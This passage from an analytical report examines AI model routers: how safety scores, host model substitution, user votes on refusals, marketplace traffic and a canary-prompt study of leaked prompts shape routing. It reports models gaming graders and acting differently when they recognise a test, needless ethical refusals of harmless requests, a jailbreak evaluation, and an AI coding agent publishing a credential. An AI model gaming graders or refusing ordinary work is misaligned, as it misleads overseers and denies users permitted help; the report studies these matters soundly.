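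One experiment tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late version's behavior depended much more on what it had learned about the grader.

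These were not the models that OpenAI released, and the experiment did not measure attack success rates. But it shows why a router's operator may learn less from a good safety score as this kind of training expands. A model that pleases graders could refuse every harmful request in a test, and the operator still would not know what it does when no one is grading. The tendency is also difficult to test for directly. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised the setup as a test and chose the answer they thought would look best.

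The obvious countermeasure is to compare test results with real use, as OpenAI has started doing. A router's operator is well placed to do this because it handles real requests for many developers' models. But if 3% of requests are risky, as in the earlier example, and the model answers 10% of those harmfully, the operator would have to grade the answers to about 6,700 requests to find 20 harmful ones. A test would need only 200 risky prompts to find as many. The operator would also need permission to read customers' requests, and customers who insist on zero data retention have refused it.

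### Serving a different model from the one tested

A safety score may be accurate for the model tested while customers receive a different one. In April 2025, Meta entered Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They added the public version to the leaderboard and changed their rules. Under the 2026 rules, a developer that wants an early score must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

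Hosts have more opportunities to do this, because many of them can run the same open-weight model and customers see only the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a host could cut its costs. It could use a smaller model, or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and it could do so for only some requests. It could also recognise test prompts, send those to the real model, and use a cheaper one for all other requests.

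The largest recent audit, *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), found few clear cases of a host substituting a different model for the one it claimed to run. Parikh asked each host's version of a model for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a bird". Models tend to favor different answers, and in a test on 94 models, 40 answers identified the right one 92.5% of the time. Parikh checked 96 services on OpenRouter, each a single host running one of 13 open-weight models, for a total of $7.20. The answers matched the claimed model in 92 cases.

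One of the other four services sold Gemma 4, a Google model, as Llama 4 Maverick. The model usually identified itself as Gemma 4, and the service billed for exactly the number of tokens Gemma 4 would use. The host replied that it was running Meta's official version but did not explain the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and the service had disappeared from its marketplace by 20 October. A second service appeared to be running the right model with reasoning switched off, and the remaining two cases were unresolved.

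A single host that serves the wrong model can affect many customers. When Parikh sent ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick without choosing a host, the bills showed that four had gone to the one running Gemma 4 instead. A router that had picked Maverick for its safety score would have been using the wrong score for those four requests. The host was paid for them whether Gemma 4 is safer or less safe than Maverick.

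Problems are more common among unofficial resellers, which sell access to models in places where the developers do not. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked 24 services from three resellers, and 11 appeared to be running a different model from the one advertised. They also rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. Under one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. Under another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one reseller.

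These differences show that a safety score can rise or fall depending on the seller. They are weaker evidence that model swapping caused the change, because the services in both examples passed the identity check. The resellers may have changed the settings or added filters. Their customers also differ from a router's, and the researchers excluded marketplaces like OpenRouter that disclose where they send requests.

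Providers make some changes only to save money, without considering safety. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. The six that ran it at lower precision scored 5.5 points worse on one mathematics test and 9 points worse on another. These scores show a loss of ability, but they do not show whether the model also became less safe. Cai and colleagues warn that it might.

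Identity checks are cheap to run, but hosts can evade them. Parikh notes that a host could send the public questions to the real model or train a cheaper one to copy its answers. It is also hard to detect a host that replaces the model for only a small share of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a method for catching this and reports that other tests that tolerate the same legitimate differences in settings could not detect a 10% substitution rate from 200 requests. Stricter tests would wrongly accuse honest hosts, because answers can also differ for harmless reasons, such as how a host formats prompts (*DiFR*, 2025).

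Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted hardware, which can certify the software it is running. But hosts would have to adopt it, and those with something to hide have the least reason to. It would also confirm only that the host was running the right model, not that the model was safe.

An operator could avoid the question of identity by testing each host's answers directly. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) describes a router that continually measures the quality of answers to decide which hosts may receive each kind of task. Testing safety with 200 prompts on each of Parikh's 96 services would mean grading 19,200 answers every round. The operator would also have to mix the prompts into ordinary traffic, since a host that recognised them could answer safely only during the test.

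## What users choose when models refuse

Refusing more requests can improve a model's safety score, but users may prefer a model that answers. When a router learns from users' preferences, those preferences directly affect which models receive traffic. For example, Arena's router, Max, picks a model for each prompt using more than 5 million votes from Arena's users. If voters dislike refusals, a router trained on their votes will tend to send fewer prompts to models that refuse, even if its operator never intended to penalise caution.

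### How voters treat refusals

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 Arena comparisons, in which users picked the better of two anonymous models' answers or declared a tie. It excluded longer conversations, where users might have reworded a request to get around a refusal.

Pasch labelled 3,500 of the answers by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. Ethical refusals cited grounds such as law, morality or safety, while technical refusals cited a limitation, such as having no access to current gold prices. Refusals that gave both kinds of reason counted as ethical. Disclaimers, which warned the user but still attempted the task, had their own categories. The classifier correctly labelled 88% of answers not used in training.

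| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave a normal answer, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%. Ethical refusals still did worse after Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, answer length and how closely the answers matched the prompt.

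Pasch suggests that users accept a technical limit as a fact about the software but take an ethical refusal as a judgement of themselves. This is a guess, because the votes do not record users' reasons. If Pasch is right, developers have chosen an unpopular way to refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which examined 3,200 pairs of requests and responses, found that most models justify their refusals on ethical grounds, shifting the blame to the user.

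The penalty also depended on what the user had asked for. Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate speech and requests for help with crime. It flagged only 30% of them. The rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of the time and lost 43% of the time on flagged prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on the others. They did best on hate speech and illegal activity, winning 15% to 17% of the time.

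Voters may have thought these refusals were justified. But when a request is plainly harmful, both models are more likely to refuse, which leaves the voter no real answer to prefer. About half the comparisons involving illegal activity ended in a tie, which fits this explanation. Pasch's figures by topic do not adjust for how the other model responded. Even on flagged prompts, refusals lost about four times as often as they won.

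A developer can win back some votes through wording. Among ethical refusals, those one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 percentage points higher, and those that addressed the prompt more closely, again by one standard deviation, had a win rate 1.6 points higher. Longer refusals often give reasons or suggest alternatives, but Pasch measured their length, not whether they did either.

### What a router learns from the votes

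These votes can supply the quality term, q, in the routing rule from the first section, U = q − λc − wh. If a tie counts as half a win, a normal answer scores about 0.515 on average and an ethical refusal about 0.285. A router that used these scores as q would deduct 0.23 for refusing.

Suppose two models cost the same, and one refuses a request that the other answers. If the answer is certain to be harmful, the router will choose the refusal once the safety weight, w, exceeds 0.23. If the answer has a one-in-ten chance of being harmful, w must exceed 2.3. A router without a safety term would choose the answer in both cases. The true penalty for refusing is probably larger than 0.23, because Pasch's averages include comparisons where both models refused.

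A change in a model's caution would barely affect a router that rated each model by its average score. Ethical refusals made up only 2.7% of the answers in Pasch's data, so doubling that share would lower a model's average by about 0.006. A router that predicts the vote on each request can learn which requests the cautious model tends to refuse. It would then send those requests to a more permissive model and leave the cautious one with the harmless requests. A classifier that diverts risky requests to the safest model does the opposite.

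Kassem and colleagues saw this pattern in some routers trained on votes. Those routers had not necessarily learned to avoid refusals, since the harmful requests may have looked easy enough for a weak model.

A router that relies on user votes could do a lot of harm while giving developers only a small incentive to become more permissive. If 3% of requests are risky, a cautious developer that started answering them could gain at most 3% more traffic. But the router would already be sending those requests to whichever model was willing to answer. The operator could prevent this by estimating safety separately from usefulness, as Zhang and colleagues did, instead of using votes to measure both.

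### Whether AI judges are kinder

An operator can also train a router on AI judgments, which are cheaper than human votes. A follow-up study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), used GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to judge the same Arena comparisons. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama did, compared with 8% when users judged.

Part of this increase arose because the judges declared far fewer ties than people did. Leaving out the ties gives a fairer comparison. These are the shares of the remaining contests that each type of answer won, calculated from Pasch's rounded figures:

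| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The judges treated normal answers and technical refusals much as people did, but were more than twice as likely as people to favour an ethical refusal. People liked ethical refusals least, while both judges preferred them to technical ones. Pasch thinks the judges learned this from their own safety training, but did not test this.

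Two routers trained on the same answers could therefore treat a cautious developer differently, depending on whether people or AI judges graded the answers. The AI judges' verdicts would help a developer that refused dangerous requests, but also one that cited safety to refuse harmless requests. Pasch takes no position on whether the people or the judges were right. In most of the comparisons, nobody had established whether a full answer would have caused harm.

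### Softer ways to refuse

A model can also decline without saying so. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how people react to different kinds of refusal. They recruited 480 people in the United States and gave each of them eight requests to a chatbot, along with a reason for making each one. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book, or might want material to offend people with. The participant then saw one of five kinds of response and rated it:

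- a bare refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- an offer of help with something related
- "partial compliance", which gives general information but leaves out anything the user could act on
- a full answer

Participants preferred full answers whether their assigned motive was innocent or malicious. Partial compliance was the best-liked alternative, with less than half the negative effect of a bare refusal on ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction. Motive had a negligible effect on ratings overall, but participants playing malicious users, whom a safe model ought to refuse, reacted worst to being refused.

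The participants were playing roles, and Zheng and colleagues could not check how well they kept to them. The requests were worded innocently, and the researchers screened out harmful answers, so the study does not show how people would react to a model that helped with something truly dangerous.

Pasch found that answers with an ethical disclaimer won 27% of their contests against normal answers, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. A developer that replaced some refusals with safe, partial answers might therefore keep most of its safety and lose fewer votes.

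The developer's own training may discourage partial compliance, which Zheng and colleagues define as a deliberately vague answer that does not disclose that anything is missing. They tested six systems that score answers, including five reward models, which developers use to score a model's responses during training. These systems often rated partial compliance lowest of the four alternatives to a full answer, and the nine language models in the study used it less often than the other three. A safety scorer could also mistake a vague answer on a dangerous subject for a refusal or a harmful reply. Users with a legitimate need may not realise that the answer is incomplete and that they should look elsewhere.

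### Who answers the risky requests

If users leave a model that refuses, its competitors can build a business on the requests it turns down. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) study this in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, using Arena votes and a discrete choice model, a statistical method that infers what people value from the options they pick. Their analysis covers whether users make a safe or a risky request and which AI model they use, given that it might refuse.

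The paper finds that proprietary models give better answers and hold larger market shares, but also refuse more often than open-source ones. Weaker open-source models can therefore compete for risky requests, even though they would lose on quality elsewhere. As a result, strict moderation by the leading companies makes the market less concentrated. If a regulator required all models to follow the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated in favour of the proprietary companies. The public abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

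Suppose that 10% of requests are risky, and that the proprietary model refuses them while the open-source model answers them. If all users prefer the proprietary model whenever it will answer, the open-source model gets only the risky 10%. If a rule then makes both models refuse those requests, or both answer them, the open-source model has no traffic left.

A strict safety threshold in a popular router could have a similar effect, because it would cut off traffic to the permissive models. An operator might well accept that, since some of the traffic is for harmful purposes. But regulators who want both safer models and more competitors may have to accept less of one to get more of the other. Kireyev and Vitorino's framework is meant to identify the moderation policies that best balance the two.

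Quirke and colleagues hoped that routers would help small companies that did one thing well. A small company can specialize in a model that answers requests other models refuse. Without a router, users have to find such a model themselves after a refusal, but a router trained on their votes could send them to it automatically.

Kireyev and Vitorino estimate market shares with a statistical model of how people would choose, because Arena picks which two AI models compete. Voters also face no prices or switching costs, as Caoui (2025) points out in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, another study based on Arena votes. In a real market, a company that has built its software around one model might tolerate more refusals before switching.

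### Trust and the assistants people use

People can resent a refusal and still keep using the assistant that gave it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven AI chat services. When asked what frustrated them most, 15.3% of the 170 who answered complained of censorship, such as needless refusals and blocked creative work. Only made-up facts drew more complaints. ChatGPT and Claude drew a disproportionate share of the censorship complaints, yet had among the highest satisfaction ratings.

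In a survey by Awan and colleagues, Grok's users rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it, which suggests that some people seek out a more permissive model. But only 26 Grok users answered that question, and the researchers recruited respondents mainly through technology forums.

This group appears to be small. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), a larger survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026, found that 1.8% used Grok as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini and 7% for Claude.

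The most trusted assistant did not have the most users. Among people who ranked both assistants in each pair, 59% placed Claude above ChatGPT for trustworthiness and 66% placed it above Gemini. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, but for only 41% of people who had heard of it and did not use it. Using Claude may have made people trust it, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to use it. A developer that earned trust by making its model safer might wait a long time for new users, because people who had never tried the model would not know it was safer.

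Trust in this survey had more to do with personal information than with dangerous answers. Zou also asked people to choose between subscription plans that differed in price, advertising and data handling. Their choices implied they would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. These choices were hypothetical, and only 18% said they had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

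For a router, this is better evidence of demand for compliance filters than for safety scores. The plans did not differ in how often the model refused or gave harmful answers, so the experiment does not measure what users would pay for a safer model.

### People who have no vote

Most of this evidence concerns individuals, while much of a commercial router's traffic comes from businesses. Caoui describes Arena's voters as researchers, engineers and other technically minded early adopters, and they may differ from both the public and companies. A voter can ignore an offensive joke, but a bank whose chatbot tells one may face complaints, bad publicity or a lawsuit, so the bank has more reason to pay for caution. It would also lose customers if its chatbot refused ordinary questions, and Arena votes cannot show how it would balance these risks.

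Votes also leave out third parties affected by the answer. Someone who asks for a convincing scam email and gets one may vote for the model that wrote it, while the people who receive the email have no say. Subscriptions and sales leave them out too, so an operator that wants to protect third parties has to measure harm separately and give it its own weight.

Even so, a developer does not have to make its model less safe to win more votes. Most of the ethical refusals in Pasch's study were responses to prompts that OpenAI's tool had not flagged. The tool will have missed some dangerous requests, but refusing to tell a mild joke or help someone cheat in a video game protects almost nobody. A developer that refused only flagged prompts would have made about 70% fewer ethical refusals and avoided the ones that voters punished most.

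## What marketplace traffic and compliance failures show

Buyers on a marketplace know which model they are using and pay for every request. Their behaviour should therefore be better evidence of what a safer model is worth to its developer than votes on Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers for free. OpenRouter is the best-studied of these marketplaces. Its traffic reveals little about the effect of safety scores, but its rules on data handling were seriously tested in November 2026, when it removed three hosts after security researchers found that customers' prompts were leaking.

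### What OpenRouter lets buyers choose

A buyer on OpenRouter usually chooses the model, and the router then chooses a host to run it. The settings for choosing a host cover price, speed, reliability and data handling, but they don't include a safety score. A buyer who wants a safer model has to look up safety scores elsewhere and then request the model by name. A developer that made its model safer would gain traffic only if buyers noticed, because the router would not send it extra requests by itself.

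A host can gain traffic automatically by promising to handle data carefully, because buyers can filter hosts by data policy. But by default OpenRouter allows hosts that may store data, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). A separate account setting excludes hosts that train models on customers' data, but a buyer who uses it may still be sending prompts to a host that stores them.

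A host's reward for promising not to store data depends on how many buyers change their default settings. If few do, a host that stores everything loses little business.

### Why people switch models

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses OpenRouter's public usage figures, which Fradkin collected daily from 11 January to 11 April 2025. The data cover 249 models, but the study concentrates on what happened when three of them came out: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

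All three releases attracted a lot of traffic immediately, and the initial jump levelled off within a few weeks. The sources of that traffic differed. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell clearly when its successor came out, while use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama did not obviously change. After the two Gemini releases, Fradkin saw no clear fall in the use of rival models, which suggests that the Gemini models mainly brought new use to the marketplace.

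A developer gains little when customers move from its old model to its new one. Suppose Anthropic released a version of Claude that differed only in being safer, and 90% of the new version's traffic came from the old one. Anthropic's total traffic would rise by only a tenth of the new version's traffic.

The study cannot establish whether safety attracted any of this traffic, because each new model differed from the older ones in several ways. OpenRouter's total traffic also grew from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion, so a model could lose customers to a rival while its traffic rose. Fradkin warns that if a large app joined OpenRouter around the time of a model's release, the traffic it brought could be mistaken for an effect of the release.

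One comparison shows that buyers care about more than price and test results. People used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost more ($3 per million tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on a coding test (60.4%, compared with 72.9%). This may be partly because the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenRouter was free but limited how much developers could use it.

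Fradkin suggests other reasons for Claude's popularity, such as its brand, how well it works with particular coding tools, or some quality that tests miss. The paper also lists features that may set models apart in general, including speed, downtime and licence terms, but safety is not among them. Safety could be part of a brand's appeal, but neither Fradkin nor Guo and colleagues separate it from the other things buyers like.

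Fradkin also finds that users of the same app choose different models. In two popular coding apps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with substantial use of several others. Two chat apps also had a mix of models, though a different one. This supports one part of Quirke and colleagues' case for routing, that people will use several models if switching is easy, but it does not show that they switch to safer ones.

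### Growth despite poor safety scores

In a much larger study, *State of AI*, staff at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025 (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). They could see which model handled each request and how many tokens it used, but not the text, so they could not tell whether a model had refused or had written something harmful.

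Open-weight models grew to about a third of the traffic by late 2025, and Chinese open-weight models accounted for much of the increase. Their share rose from a low of 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13% over the year. DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as any other developer's open-weight models.

DeepSeek is a useful test case because its models did badly in a safety evaluation published in September 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. When CAISI used a common technique for getting past refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

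CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in promoting American models. But DeepSeek R1 also did much worse than GPT-5 in Stanford's HarmBench results, described earlier.

So a model can attract a great deal of traffic despite poor safety results, but this does not show that buyers ignored those results. DeepSeek's models were cheap, and their traffic might have grown even faster if they had been safer. Much of that traffic came before CAISI published its evaluation, so those buyers could not have reacted to it. Some buyers may have known about the weaknesses and added their own filters.

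The poor scores might even have helped DeepSeek attract traffic. Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay was unusually popular on OpenRouter, and their roleplay category includes adult content, which some models refuse to write. Kireyev and Vitorino's study of refusals suggests that open-weight models can attract requests that leading proprietary models refuse. Without the text of the requests, nobody can say how much of DeepSeek's traffic came this way.

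Aubakirova and colleagues also compared models' prices with their usage. Models priced 10% lower were used only about 0.5% to 0.7% more. But expensive models are often better, and their quality keeps demand up, so buyers might respond much more strongly if one model's price fell and nothing else about it changed. The small difference is therefore weak evidence that buyers barely care about price and that safety has plenty of room to influence their choices.

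Comparing safety scores with traffic would have the same flaw. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the safest models in Stanford's tests, but they were also among the most capable. If they received more traffic than weaker models, their capability alone might explain it.

A better study would look for a case where a safety score changed but the model did not. The sharp rise in F5 Labs' security score for Grok 4.3 between July and August 2026 is one example. If Grok 4.3's traffic had risen afterward compared with that of similar models, buyers would probably have been responding to the score, though flat traffic might only have meant that few buyers had read F5's report.

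### Two million planted secrets

Researchers can test a promise about data more directly than they can measure demand for safety. The security company Dragos tested such a promise in 2026 by hiding traceable secrets in prompts and waiting to see whether anyone used them. Moore (2026) announced the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on 19 November.

Between July and November, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a web link and a set of credentials, such as keys to accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty and recorded every attempt to use the keys. Each link and set of credentials appeared in only one prompt, so any use of them meant that a person or program had read that prompt.

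KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how Dragos also tried to map the route each request took. The researchers included the address of an image on their own server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time of the fetch. They also sent slightly faulty requests, and each router passed back the error message from the system behind it, which exposed the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it could not identify.

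The prompts leaked in three different ways, and only some of them involved a host breaking its word.

In the most serious leaks, attackers had broken into three hosts and were stealing data, in one case since mid-July. None of the hosts knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, an attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one host during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), some of the keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. The hosts were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

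At the other two hosts, some of the stolen requests had zero data retention turned on. Those hosts may have been deleting prompts as promised, but that doesn't stop an attacker from copying requests as they arrive.

The second kind of leak came from small resellers on a marketplace that Dragos did not name. They offered models at the lowest prices, switched on logging, and collected the prompts they received. Most appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to the researchers' servers. Dragos found that a separate router had been quietly forwarding some of its customers' requests to this marketplace, so people who had never heard of the marketplace could have had their prompts read there. The router's operator told Dragos that it had stopped forwarding them.

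These resellers show the risk of routing mainly on price. Someone who wants to read other people's prompts can afford to sell answers at a loss, and a router that picks the cheapest host will send them the requests.

The third kind of leak involved a Chinese developer, whose systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models between July and October. They opened the links in about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention. Buyers could not avoid this by using American hosts that resold the developer's models, because prompts sent to those hosts set off the same activity.

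Both software and people read the prompts. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of them, somebody posted the link from it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, people had opened it on three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the company only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

### How the companies explained it

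Dragos did not name the developer in its post, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax, which makes a popular family of open-weight models. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* summarises the explanation MiniMax gave on 24 November. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and opened some of them automatically. It acknowledged that the requests included some marked for zero retention.

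MiniMax said it had since switched off the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the links from the logs. It also said it had found no sign, other than the links being opened, that prompts or answers in the requests it checked had reached third parties.

This could explain the automatic visits, and a log of links would also have let an employee copy one into a chat. It does not explain why security monitoring would keep links from prompts that customers had asked not to have stored. Dragos concluded that the full prompts had been stored, not only the links. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because MiniMax controls the systems and has deleted the links.

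If MiniMax's account is right, a system meant to improve security led to a broken privacy promise. Google's misuse monitoring creates a similar conflict, though Google discloses in its terms that it may keep flagged prompts. OpenRouter has to know about such a practice to take it into account when deciding which hosts qualify for a request.

Another host, Together AI, reported a leak on 21 November. According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the company had kept samples of customers' prompts, mostly from four days in June and July, in a private store for testing software. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential for that store into a public code repository, and somebody used it to download the samples. The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. Together said it had been authorised to collect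 the samples.

### How OpenRouter responded

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026) announced that the company had removed three hosts from its marketplace and notified every customer who might have been affected. It had also withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's service for one model). The researchers had not flagged some of these endpoints, but OpenRouter included them as a precaution. The findings showed no break-in at OpenRouter itself.

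OpenRouter had still not named the three hosts by 1 December. Dragos has not named the three that suffered break-ins either, and KBY Technologies points out that neither company has said whether they are the same three. In its announcement, OpenRouter links to public notices from Novita, Phala and Together but does not say that it removed any of them.

OpenRouter also said it was adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continually, and was checking whether hosts were forwarding requests to anyone else. Endpoints that lost their zero-retention status would have to pass validation to regain it.

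Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, called the zero-retention setting "sort of a wish, not a hard rule" and advised buyers to choose their hosts by name. The post goes too far in saying that hosts had simply broken their promises and that there was no security breach, since Dragos found both broken promises and a breach. The difference matters to an operator because a host that lies needs a different remedy from one that was breached without knowing it.

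### The trouble with taking a host's word

Prakash's simulation showed that a router can do worse than chance when it trusts providers' claims about themselves. Dragos's findings show how such trust can fail with real hosts. OpenRouter had been sending the most sensitive requests to endpoints whose zero-retention status was wrong in some cases, and an outside company found the errors.

The privacy setting made no visible difference for at least one developer. Its systems opened links in about two-thirds of the prompts that asked for privacy, and in more than half of all prompts. If the setting had worked, the rate for private prompts should have been close to zero. That rate was higher than the overall rate, but this does not show that the developer singled out private prompts, since Dragos may have sent them to different models or through different hosts.

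A host can also make an honest promise that it can't keep. A reseller might store nothing itself and still pass each prompt to a company that does. Novita published a notice about requests to MiniMax's models, and Atlas Cloud, which resells some of those models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to the models as exposed. Every system a prompt passes through can read all of it, so a compliance filter protects the buyer only if it covers all of those systems.

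If somebody uses a planted key that appeared in only one prompt, that prompt has leaked, and no judge has to interpret a model's answer, as one would in a safety test. A clean result is much weaker evidence, because a host could store every prompt for years and still pass if it never touched the planted links or keys. Now that Dragos has published its method, a dishonest host also has reason to avoid anything that looks like bait.

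Testing also has to be frequent. Suppose an attacker copies everything that reaches a host, but only for about seven hours a month, or 1% of the time. If an operator sends ten test prompts a month at random times, there is about a 10% chance that the attacker copies at least one. With 300 prompts, the chance is about 95%. Even then, the operator learns of the theft only if the attacker tries to use what was in a copied prompt.

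The results can also be ambiguous when software opens a link. Dragos found that large American providers also returned to links after a request, and one was still visiting a link more than two months after a single request to its search service. A search service has reason to visit web pages, but less reason to keep doing so for two months. An operator that removed every host whose systems opened a link would probably remove some for ordinary security scanning as well as others for real misuse.

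### Removing a host as a penalty

OpenRouter used two penalties of very different strength. Removing a host ends all its traffic from the marketplace, but an endpoint that loses only its zero-retention status can still receive requests from buyers who have not asked for zero retention.

The weaker penalty does little by itself to discourage lying. A host that falsely claims to store nothing gains extra traffic until somebody catches it. If it then loses only the status, it is no worse off than if it had never made the claim, and it keeps what it earned from the extra traffic. The risk of lawsuits or angry customers may still deter it.

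Removal can cost a host more than it gained by breaking its promise. Suppose that keeping the promise costs a host $20,000 a month, perhaps because it can no longer use customers' prompts to improve its software, and that removal would cost it $200,000 in future profit. Breaking the promise then pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 10% a month. An operator can raise that chance by testing more often, so OpenRouter's plan for continual checks matters at least as much as the removals.

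The threat of removal affects hosts that suffer break-ins differently. None of the three hosts in Dragos's research had chosen to leak anything or knew about the leaks. The threat gives such hosts a reason to spend more on security, and perhaps to plant secrets of their own, but it could also tempt them to keep quiet about any theft they discover.

OpenRouter's decision not to name the hosts adds to that problem. Its list now includes Novita, Phala and Together, which published notices, but omits hosts that said nothing. OpenRouter acknowledges that some affected hosts have not posted publicly, and is encouraging all of them to write up what happened. In the meantime, the more open companies may suffer most of the reputational damage. Buyers who use other marketplaces also cannot tell which three hosts OpenRouter no longer trusts, so those hosts can keep selling elsewhere.

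Some of the 125 endpoints removed as a precaution may have belonged to hosts that were keeping their promises, and these hosts lost traffic because OpenRouter could not yet tell them apart from the others. For a customer sending medical records, wrongly removing a compliant host is probably better than keeping a noncompliant one. But if compliant hosts were often removed, hosts would have less reason to comply, since they could lose their status either way. The validation that OpenRouter now requires lets honest hosts regain their status, provided it tests what they do instead of just asking for another promise.

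These measures must have moved some traffic, because requests that required zero retention could no longer go to the 125 endpoints. Hosts that still qualified would have picked up many of those requests. OpenRouter has not said how many requests were affected. The affected hosts could have lost a large or very small share of their business, depending on how many buyers use the setting.

MiniMax's traffic could also help show whether buyers punish a company when the router leaves the choice to them. Its models had gone from no traffic to a substantial amount within a single quarter of 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, so its customers had shown that they were willing to switch. A researcher could compare use of its models before and after 22 November with use of similar Chinese models, counting requests that required zero retention separately because the router would have moved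 those automatically. A fall in the other requests would show that buyers were choosing to leave, although it would be evidence of concern about their data and not about what the model writes.

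## When AI companies route their own traffic for safety

A marketplace can penalize a careless host by sending its requests to a competitor. But a company that routes requests among its own models usually gets paid whichever model answers, so any pressure to route well has to come from customers who complain or leave, or from governments. OpenAI and Anthropic both run or have run such routers, using a classifier to divert only the risky requests. Two companies are too few to support a general rule, but both have published a good deal about what they did, and their customers objected loudly.

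### ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI set out its plan on 2 September 2025 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. When ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress, it would hand the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI said that in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

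Users noticed the switching in late September. Many of the angriest were paying subscribers who had chosen a particular model, often GPT-4o, an older one known for its warmth. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that they could not turn the router off or easily tell when it had switched models. One called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". Another subscriber complained on OpenAI's forum, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, that the switching was disrupting ongoing projects.

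Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that the router acted on one message at a time, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This only partly answered the complaint about secrecy, because users who did not suspect a switch had no reason to ask. Turley also described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which, as The Decoder pointed out, covers much more than acute distress.

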